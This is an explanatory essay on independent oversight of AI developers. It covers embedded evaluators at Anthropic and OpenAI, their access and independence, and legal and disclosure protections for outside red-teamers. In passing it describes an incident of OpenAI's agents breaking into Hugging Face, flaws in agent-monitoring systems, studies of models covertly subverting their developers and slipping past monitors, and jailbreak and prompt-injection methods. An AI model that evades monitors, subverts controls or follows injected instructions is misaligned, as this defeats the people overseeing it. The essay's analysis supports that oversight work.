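A redaction statement can work as intended and still leave readers with little to examine. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

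METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The missing evidence matters more because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and experts outside the two organisations, who might have read it differently, can't examine it.

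Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a "roadmap" and so increase the risks METR was worried about. He also called the information commercially sensitive. The safety argument is plausible, but it supports the same redactions as the commercial one, so outsiders can't tell how much each influenced the decision.

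A few weeks earlier, Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had argued against relying on private judgment. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Experts in a mature field can accept a colleague's verdict without seeing the evidence because they know how she reached it, but experts in a young field need the evidence to work out what the methods should be.

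METR seems to have been free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

One partial remedy is to have an outsider check the redactions. In 2025, Anthropic showed METR the full and redacted drafts of its pilot risk report, and METR commented publicly on the company's redaction decisions. A second evaluator could do the same for METR's reports, provided the developer had no say in choosing that evaluator.

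## Can outsiders work inside the company and stay independent?

METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research only because Anthropic let METR's staff look inside the company, where they had data on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks this data rules out the view that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. He notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue for that view. METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, so the access seems to have changed their minds.

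Embedding outside evaluators in a company is an attempt to give them an insider's access while keeping them independent. An evaluator who works alongside the company's engineers for months will learn things that no visitor would, but will probably also come to like some of those engineers, which could make it harder to stay independent. The company also controls the evaluator's building pass, laptop and introductions to staff, so it can slow down an unwelcome investigation without openly refusing anything.

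Outsiders had worked inside AI companies for short periods before anyone publicly promised such an arrangement. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

In his essay of September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio.

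Six days later, Anthropic explained in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators would have "access comparable to an employee's". They could watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases them, and talk directly to employees. They could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents to the public.

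The access Anthropic described for embedded evaluators goes well beyond red teaming a model. A red team given a week to attack an unreleased model may find out what the model can do, but it won't learn whether managers ignored a warning. Embedded evaluators could investigate both. Anthropic admitted that there were no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

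### Accenture and the open letter

Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first partner for this work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is to red-team Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: companies building the most advanced AI should not own or govern the evaluator, and the evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them or accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

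Accenture struggles to meet the condition about other business. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with a practice built around Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on the model. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, it would be criticising a product that its parent company helps clients adopt. A fixed fee for the evaluation wouldn't remove that conflict, because Accenture's financial interest is in its other contracts.

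Anthropic presents Accenture's commercial experience as a qualification, because it expects Accenture's knowledge of how businesses and governments use AI to help in evaluating its models. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that the arrangement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

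Anthropic's choice of Accenture has some merit. Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing Anthropic more easily than a small testing firm could. It can also hire more people than nonprofits can. But knowledge of how businesses use AI is more relevant to failures that affect customers than to whether a model in training is learning to deceive its developer. The people who wrote the letter would also presumably reply that Anthropic could have found an evaluator with business experience and no stake in selling Claude.

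METR comes closer to meeting the letter's conditions. It entered talks with Anthropic on the basis that it would use its own funding, and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The letter's minimum conditions cover organisations and money, but not friendships, shared donors or former jobs.

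An evaluator would struggle to hire only people without these connections. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. She has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers. Excluding everyone who had worked for a leading developer would remove many of the people who know where to look for problems. An evaluator can at least disclose these ties and keep staff off investigations of their former teams.

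Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. Two or three honest groups with similar backgrounds might still make the same mistakes at every company.

### The summer pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI had tried embedding outside researchers before either pledge. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The pilot ran from July 21 to August 11, 2026. It began five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents, but it was separate from the investigation of that break-in.

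CNA reports that the two researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found flaws in the monitoring. OpenAI later said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, which is more useful than a summary to an engineer repairing the monitor. The public, including customers and legislators, got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose the redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

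The escorts and company devices make it harder for a researcher to leave with OpenAI's code, though the researcher could still remember it. An escort could also discourage employees from speaking frankly. These precautions probably did little harm in a technical exercise, because the researchers could show that a flaw existed by exploiting it. They would do more harm in an inquiry into how managers had responded to a warning, where much of the evidence might be what employees say in private.

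OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system while the researchers tested it, and their assessment covers the system as it stood on or before July 21. An evaluator who stayed longer could have tested the later version and checked the repairs.

### METR moves into Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. That access is roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

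According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026), Anthropic's announcement named four things that evaluators of the most advanced models need. They need enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model is only pretending to be aligned. They also need financial and operational independence from the company, the ability to see how it trained the models and how the safeguards work, and the freedom to publish their observations.

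Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, apart from the excluded subjects. This default lets an employee answer an unexpected question without first asking a manager. It should also help METR find things it didn't know to ask about.

So far, Anthropic has given this arrangement, the highest of its three tiers, only to METR. Evaluators in the middle tier can also publish without approval, but don't have an employee's access. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

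Anthropic described its other partnerships as at an early stage, with less access and weaker publication rights than METR has. So the partner that Anthropic pays, and announced as its step towards embedding, began with less freedom than METR, a nonprofit it doesn't pay. This is probably appropriate, because an evaluator with a commercial interest in Claude would gain less credibility from employee-level access than METR does.

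### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on November 16, 2026, the day California sued it. Two of them, Apollo Research and METR, already had long experience of testing its models. The other two were Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI models, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside them (interpretability). ITPro reports that OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House accord of September.

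The table gives the terms OpenAI and the assessors announced, mostly as quoted by thezvi. Reinforcement learning, which appears in METR's row, trains a model by having it attempt tasks and using a scoring system to reward its successes.

| Assessor | Question | Duration | Access | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | Four months, with a team of six | At first, selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and behaviour they flagged | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Two reports, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
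| METR | What misaligned behaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tools may have missed? | Not stated | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Not stated | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, and documents supporting OpenAI's safety arguments | Approved researchers | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
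| Goodfire | What can a model's internal activity reveal about problems during training? | Not stated | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not stated | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The two sides agree on the scope of each assessment in advance. Within that scope, METR can set its own priorities, decide what to search for and change its experiments as it learns. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, on monitoring, depended on further agreement about its scope.

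An outside assessment can have a broad scope, as Apollo's does. Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developer's controls, that strong tests and red teaming don't provoke them to try, that they haven't tried during use inside OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. The claims support one another. For example, if the reasoning behind an attempt is hard to detect, finding no attempts is weak evidence that none occurred.

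Suppose a monitor has an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt at subversion. If models made ten attempts, the chance of missing all of them would be about 3% (0.7¹⁰). If they made one, the chance of missing it would be 70%. A clean record would then be strong evidence against frequent subversion but weak evidence against a rare attempt. Apollo needs access to the monitor as well as its records to judge how reassuring the records are.

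Goodfire's work is the least like an independent assessment. Its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and repair training runs, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence. Still, a company that a developer recently tried to buy needs to explain to readers how it handles the conflict of interest.

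### Publishing what an employee said

Apollo can't publish information based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a week of alerts about a model's behaviour. Apollo could look for the alerts in the monitoring records and check whether anyone responded. If the records confirm her account, Apollo doesn't need OpenAI to attest to it. If they don't, because the team discussed the alerts in a meeting, Apollo has to ask OpenAI, which might confirm her account, correct it or refuse to attest.

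The rule has a sensible basis, because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and Apollo could do serious damage by publishing a rumour. A journalist would also ask the company for comment, but with three good sources could publish over its objection. Apollo would need independent evidence that OpenAI accepts as establishing the point, or would at least have to expect a dispute over whether its evidence did.

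The request for an attestation can also expose the employee. It reveals to OpenAI what Apollo has heard, and if only five approved employees work on the subject, OpenAI has five people to suspect. Apollo could wait and ask several questions at once, or ask about facts that many people know. But the most valuable disclosures are likely to be facts that few people know, which makes the employee easier to identify and these precautions less effective.

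Apollo has more protection when the dispute is about a redaction. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. If material is removed, Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. This gives Apollo more freedom than researchers had in the summer pilot or assessors had under the 2025 contracts OpenAI published.

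### How close is this to an employee's access?

On October 14, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and about limits on access. That month, METR also wrote that outsiders experimenting on unreleased models would "ideally have codebase and infrastructure access" comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. According to Mother Jones, this access would include the code used for training and the company's simulation tools.

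The next table compares those proposals with the two arrangements that the companies have described in most detail.

| Subject | METR's proposals, October 2026 | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to staff | Private interviews | Staff can share information as with a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | Approved staff, with OpenAI involved before substantive talks with others |
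| Code and internal tools | Comparable to those of an employee studying similar questions | Roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, data, records and monitoring systems, with tools for testing |
| Limits on access | Disclosed to readers | Customer data, privileged information and architecture excluded | OpenAI can withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property |
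| Publication | Timely, with openness about redactions | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Two reports; Apollo can explain the effect of redactions |

Anthropic's arrangement comes close to METR's proposals, but it excludes model architecture, which could matter. Someone asking whether a new design hides more of a model's reasoning would need to know about the design. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo is more like a well-supplied research project. Apollo has four months to study its four important claims, but it can't investigate something else.

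Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the OpenAI assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seemed really able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read employees' Slack messages to one another. In her view, interviews help because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, also complains that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessing team and the staff they meet. A developer has reason to check that an assessor won't steal its code, but approving assessors would also let it reject someone who had written a harsh report about it.

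Mowshowitz makes the more basic criticism that none of the four assessments is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments. He still calls the four organisations good choices and is glad the work is happening. Nathan Calvin, another critic he quotes, considers the collaborations a reasonable first step towards broader ones.

OpenAI replies that it gives assessors deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are examining. It told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. It also pointed to its process for getting formal statements about what assessors have learned informally.

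OpenAI has a good argument that a narrow question can produce a better answer. A team of six with four months will probably learn more about whether training encouraged subversion than about everything a large company does. But the narrow scope doesn't explain why assessors can't read Slack messages about the question they are studying, or why an employee who approaches them needs prior approval. These limits also give assessors less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised. That access may have been impractical in September, in which case OpenAI could say so and explain what it learned.

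### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators.

Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI says the dismissals were over inappropriate sharing of information in connection with an outside safety collaboration, but he doesn't take a position on whether they were justified. The former employees have mostly spoken publicly about what they think is happening to the evaluations. Mikita Balesni recalls that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already promised much more.

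When OpenAI announced the four agreements in November, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors really got an employee's access, rather than being hired for a specific job. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". All three consider the November structure unacceptable because they think it lets OpenAI hide things too easily.

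The two accounts could both be true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigation, and a company can enforce a real rule more readily against someone who causes trouble. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI treated the three fairly without knowing what information they shared and what their instructions were. The former employees have a grievance, and OpenAI has a reason to describe the dismissals as an ordinary matter of confidentiality.

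The effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend much on who is right. An employee who hears that three colleagues lost their jobs over information they gave outsiders will probably be more careful with the next outsider, either answering only the question asked or avoiding the evaluators altogether. Von Arx's blind spots would then remain hidden even if Apollo got permission to interview more people.

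OpenAI's confidentiality clauses exempt disclosures inside the company and to regulators. An employee could reasonably wonder whether either exemption covers disclosures to an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company but for somebody else and isn't a regulator.

A written rule could remove some of this uncertainty. OpenAI could list the subjects that staff must not discuss with assessors, allow everything else, and promise not to punish anyone for an honest mistake. Anthropic already lets its staff treat METR like a colleague, with named exceptions. A promise not to punish staff would be harder to enforce, since a company can usually find another reason to dismiss someone.

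### What resident inspectors have that evaluators don't

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to find risks before they harm the public. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. He points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He doubts that six people can audit a leading AI company, because employee-level access also gives them as much to read as an employee has.

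Krell is probably right about the workload. The Hugging Face investigators had only one incident to study and still had to leave most of the reading to a model. But six people can be useful without reading everything. They can sample records at random and investigate further where something looks wrong, provided nobody at the company controls the sample. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, welcomed METR's access as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

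American nuclear plants are a closer comparison on access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, stations its own inspectors at operating plants. Its regulations require the plant's owner to give them office space and access equivalent to a regular employee's, subject to the usual security and radiation rules. On paper, this is close to what Altman promised and what METR has at Anthropic.

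A nuclear plant's owner needs a licence to operate and can't choose another inspector, negotiate the scope of an inspection or leave the programme because it dislikes a finding. The inspectors report to the commission, which can order changes or shut a reactor down, whereas METR's staff report to METR, whose strongest sanction is to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI let their evaluators in voluntarily, so an evaluator who wants to return next year has to consider how the company will react to this year's report.

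The nuclear inspectors are also paid differently. The commission gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but it employs the inspectors and sets their pay. This is a working example of the pooled funding that Anthropic says it wants in the long term.

Rotation keeps inspectors from becoming too comfortable. The commission has long limited an inspector's stay at one plant to about seven years, so that someone new eventually looks at what the last inspector had stopped noticing. At an AI company, seven years would cover many generations of models, so an evaluator might need to rotate after a year or two. The drawback of frequent rotation is that each newcomer needs time to learn how the company works.

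Evaluators also need rules about which jobs they can take after they leave. Someone who moves to a rival developer takes secrets along, which is the companies' main fear. Someone who hopes to be hired by the company under evaluation may write a gentler report, which should worry the public more. A cooling-off period, during which a former evaluator can't take such jobs, reduces both risks. Federal law imposes one on senior bank examiners, who must wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised. A year would be a long wait for AI evaluators, since the companies they assess pay well and do much of the field's most interesting research. The rule could also make recruiting harder, and METR already has trouble hiring. An evaluation organization could pay departing staff during the wait, but the money would have to come from somewhere other than the companies it evaluates.

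## What can red teamers do without the developer's invitation?

Apollo and METR can work inside OpenAI only because OpenAI let them in, but anyone with an ordinary account can red-team a released model without asking. Such a tester signs no NDA, chooses the questions and doesn't have to show the developer a draft. But the tester sees only the model's outputs and has to wait until the model is released. The developer may also change or withdraw the model during a study, which makes the results hard to repeat.

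*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists dozens of studies in which uninvited outsiders found flaws in released systems. Some got past a model's safeguards by writing in languages with little training data or by using ordinary persuasion techniques. Others used a developer's own fine-tuning service to remove the safety training without the developer noticing.

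Much of this work broke the developers' terms of service, which in 2024 generally prohibited attempts to get around safeguards, whatever the purpose. To the company, a researcher who tries to get bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot looks much like someone who wants to make a bomb.

### Losing an account

The most immediate risk is that the developer closes the researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney during public-interest research. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers. In the case they do describe, Midjourney gave no warning or reason when it repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its images could plagiarise existing work. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult when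 the company has also banned the old credit card and email address.

A ban can also end a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same account. Longpre and colleagues say this risk leads researchers to choose safer subjects, such as text instead of images, or to share their findings only with close contacts. Much of the research they knew about concerned Meta's Llama models, which people can download and attack without an account, or OpenAI's models, which were capable, widely used and easy to access through the company's API. OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but many researchers were still wary of red-teaming its models. If fear of a ban deters researchers, the companies that enforce their rules most strictly may get the least outside scrutiny.

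This evidence comes from informal conversations among researchers who want more protection. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone who was too worried to start. The evidence shows that suspensions happen, but not how often.

### Computer-misuse and copyright law

Two American laws could also expose a researcher to a lawsuit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or goes beyond what it has authorised. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, holding that people who are allowed to access information don't break the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. But the court didn't decide whether a written policy can put part of a system off limits or whether that takes a technical barrier, so it is unclear how the Act applies to jailbreaks. OpenAI made a related accusation when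 it asked a court to dismiss the New York Times' copyright suit, alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

Violating the Act can also be a crime. In 2022, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Act, according to a 2026 CyberScoop article. Companies can still sue, and a later administration could withdraw the policy. The policy also applies to research on security flaws, so someone testing a chatbot for racial bias can't be sure it covers them.

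The second law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software counts as a copyrighted work, so a company could argue that its filters are such measures. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and in October 2024 it turned down one for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The NTIA, a federal agency that the Office must consult, had supported allowing the research.

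Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the Copyright Office refused the exemption because its head, Shira Perlmutter, concluded that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. She suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to help. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed part of this reasoning in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, because it clarified that some common research techniques don't violate section 1201. An exemption wouldn't have stopped companies from closing researchers' accounts, which is the problem researchers encounter most often.

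The next round has begun, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) schedules comments on new exemptions from December 7, 2026 to March 22, 2027. The Office intends to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions, which would keep the one for good-faith security research in force until October 2030. Until the Office decides on new exemptions, researchers who study other kinds of AI failure can cite Perlmutter's reasoning but have no exemption for that work.

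### The safe harbour proposal

Because the law was uncertain, Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which the company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. The promise would cover research on all behaviour that the usage policy prohibits, including hate speech and misinformation as well as security flaws. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith.

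The second promise is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, would not restrict a study because the results might embarrass it, and would let anyone it suspended appeal.

Attackers might claim to be researchers, but Longpre and colleagues argue that the legal protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards. Somebody who sold a jailbreak or kept other users' data would have broken the rules and could still be sued or prosecuted. This argument works well for lawsuits, because a judge has time to look at the evidence and reject a false claim of good faith.

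It works less well for accounts, since a company has to decide within minutes or hours whether to cut off somebody who seems to be planning an attack. Longpre and colleagues offer two ways around this:

- **Review beforehand.** Universities, nonprofits or a public body would approve researchers and give them access through traceable keys. The organisation that approved a researcher would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers using Meta's social media data.
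- **Review afterwards.** The company could suspend anyone it suspected, but would have to explain its decision and reinstate genuine researchers, ideally after an independent review.

Longpre and colleagues admit that a company could undermine the first option by choosing only a few friendly partners. A university might also hesitate to answer for everything its researchers do with a dangerous model. The second option is easier to start, but the researcher loses access during the appeal. Neither option requires a company to leave a suspicious account open just because its owner claims to be a scientist.

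A company's promise can't bind prosecutors or other companies. In some places, deliberately using a model to generate certain images is a crime, even for a red teamer. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidance on such cases and, where appropriate, protect responsible testers by law.

### Which developers offer one in 2026

In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting flaws to companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that developers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support a researcher if a third party brings a claim. The announcement does not mention keeping accounts open, so it seems to cover only the legal half of the 2024 proposal. It names Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but does not name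 any company that has adopted the text.

The best comparison of individual developers is still from 2024, when OpenAI had the broadest safe harbour of the large developers. After reading an early draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI extended its protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though it left the limits of both unclear. Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account, and both kept the final say over who was acting in good faith. IBM's more recent policy (2025) is also worded for security research.

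There seems to be no later survey, so these policies may have changed. Disputes about good faith also remain hard to settle. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide to its older framework for security research, advises both sides to look to common best practice when they disagree. A researcher can use that practice to support their case, but this advice doesn't provide an independent judge to decide the dispute.

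### How coordinated disclosure works

Safe harbours usually protect only people who follow the company's reporting rules. These rules are a form of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after the company has had time to repair it. Under the April 2023 version of OpenAI's policy, the process goes like this:

1. The researcher finds a flaw. If it exposes other people's data, or secrets such as source code or model parameters, the researcher stops testing and deletes any copies.
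2. Within 24 hours, the researcher emails OpenAI an encrypted report explaining how to reproduce the problem.
3. OpenAI takes up to 10 business days to confirm it.
4. OpenAI works on a repair. The researcher keeps the details confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days.
5. The researcher can publish. According to a separate policy, OpenAI credits finders who ask for it in any advisory it publishes.

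The fourth step gives the company much of the control that an NDA would have given it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers keep a flaw confidential for a period agreed in advance, usually 90 days, after which they can publish whether or not the company is ready. OpenAI treats 90 days as a target for itself, and the researcher still needs its permission to publish if it misses the target. OpenAI also withdraws its safe harbour from anyone who reports a flaw "under threat of full disclosure". This exclusion is presumably meant for blackmail, but a researcher might reasonably wonder whether it also covers announcing a fixed publication date.

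The 2023 policy also covers only OpenAI's websites, servers and other infrastructure. It would not protect a researcher who got ChatGPT to explain how to make a nerve agent.

### Bug bounties and flaws that nobody can fully repair

A bug bounty pays people for reporting flaws. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened its *Safety Bug Bounty* to the public. It pays for some failures that are not conventional security flaws, such as text on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private data. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI handles some of them through private programmes, including one for biological risks. In July, OpenAI (2026) made that programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Researchers have to apply, and those it accepts sign an NDA.

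Someone who discovers a jailbreak that defeats all of OpenAI's biological safeguards can publish the finding without payment and perhaps lose their account, or they can join the private programme, where they might be paid but must sign an NDA. As with other hazardous findings, there is good reason to keep the jailbreak itself secret, but the NDA, depending on its wording, could also prevent the public from learning that the safeguards had failed.

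Coordinated disclosure developed around ordinary software, where an engineer can often correct the faulty code and send everyone an update. A flaw in a language model may not come from any line of code that an engineer can correct. The developer can train the model to refuse the prompts in a report, but a reworded version may still work, and more training may make the model refuse harmless questions. A researcher who has to stay silent until the flaw is gone may therefore never be able to publish it.

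The bounty rules also favour flaws with a clear fix. OpenAI will consider rewarding flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to harm and come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Engineers understandably want reports they can act on, but this requirement gives researchers less reason to look for the problems that are hardest to fix. An attack that hijacks agents must also work at least half the time to qualify. One that worked 10% of the time would not qualify, even though the attacker could expect it to hijack about 100 of every 1,000 agents that read the page containing it.

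For such flaws, a fixed deadline for disclosure works better than waiting for a repair. After 90 days, the researcher could publish what kind of attack works and how often, without the exact prompts. Users would then know, for instance, not to let an agent read their email unsupervised.

### Getting a report to everyone affected

Even a researcher who wants to report a flaw privately may not know whom to tell. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by many of the researchers behind the safe harbour proposal, called for standard flaw reports, clear rules for testers, and disclosure programmes that cover more than security and protect the people who report through them. It also called for a shared system to distribute reports, because the same attack often works on several companies' models.

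FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in June 2026, is an attempt to build that system. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and public databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Few forms explained what to do with material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children. Many AI researchers didn't know about developers' reporting channels. The team found little evidence that developers published the reports they received or shared them with competitors whose models might have the same flaws.

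They then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted more detail. The resulting open-source form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Users first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the user to the proper authorities and goes no further. Otherwise, it produces a report that software can read, and the user decides whether to send it to developers, security agencies and incident databases. By default, the system keeps no copy, so attackers have no central store of unrepaired flaws to steal.

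Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their experience led the designers to remove some sources of confusion. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. It could keep a flaw report from staying with one company, but it can't make any recipient act on the report or publish it.

### Public red-teaming exercises

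Members of the public can also test models at organised events, even if they aren't researchers and don't know anyone at the company. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an event that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran in September and October 2024 with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Any adult living in the United States could join online, and 457 people enrolled. Participants attacked three language models in three roles, trying to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors, and a film guide to reveal spoilers.

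Humane Intelligence then chose a smaller team from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise at a computer security conference that October. Four organisations had applied to have their models or applications tested, and one of these systems could make videos from text. The red teamers worked in two groups and looked for six categories of risk from the government's list of AI risks. They also judged whether the list was useful as a guide to testing. A third exercise, with Singapore's government, tested for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries.

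These exercises bring in people a company would be unlikely to hire, and the scoring in the first one helped identify skilled testers nobody had heard of. The organisers also gave participants permission to attack the models, so they had less to fear than someone working alone. But the owners at the conference had volunteered their systems, and a company that expected to do badly could choose not to apply. Kennedy and colleagues argue that other countries could adopt the approach. They don't report how many flaws the participants found, or how many of those the owners already knew about, so it is hard to tell how much the public added to the companies' own testing.

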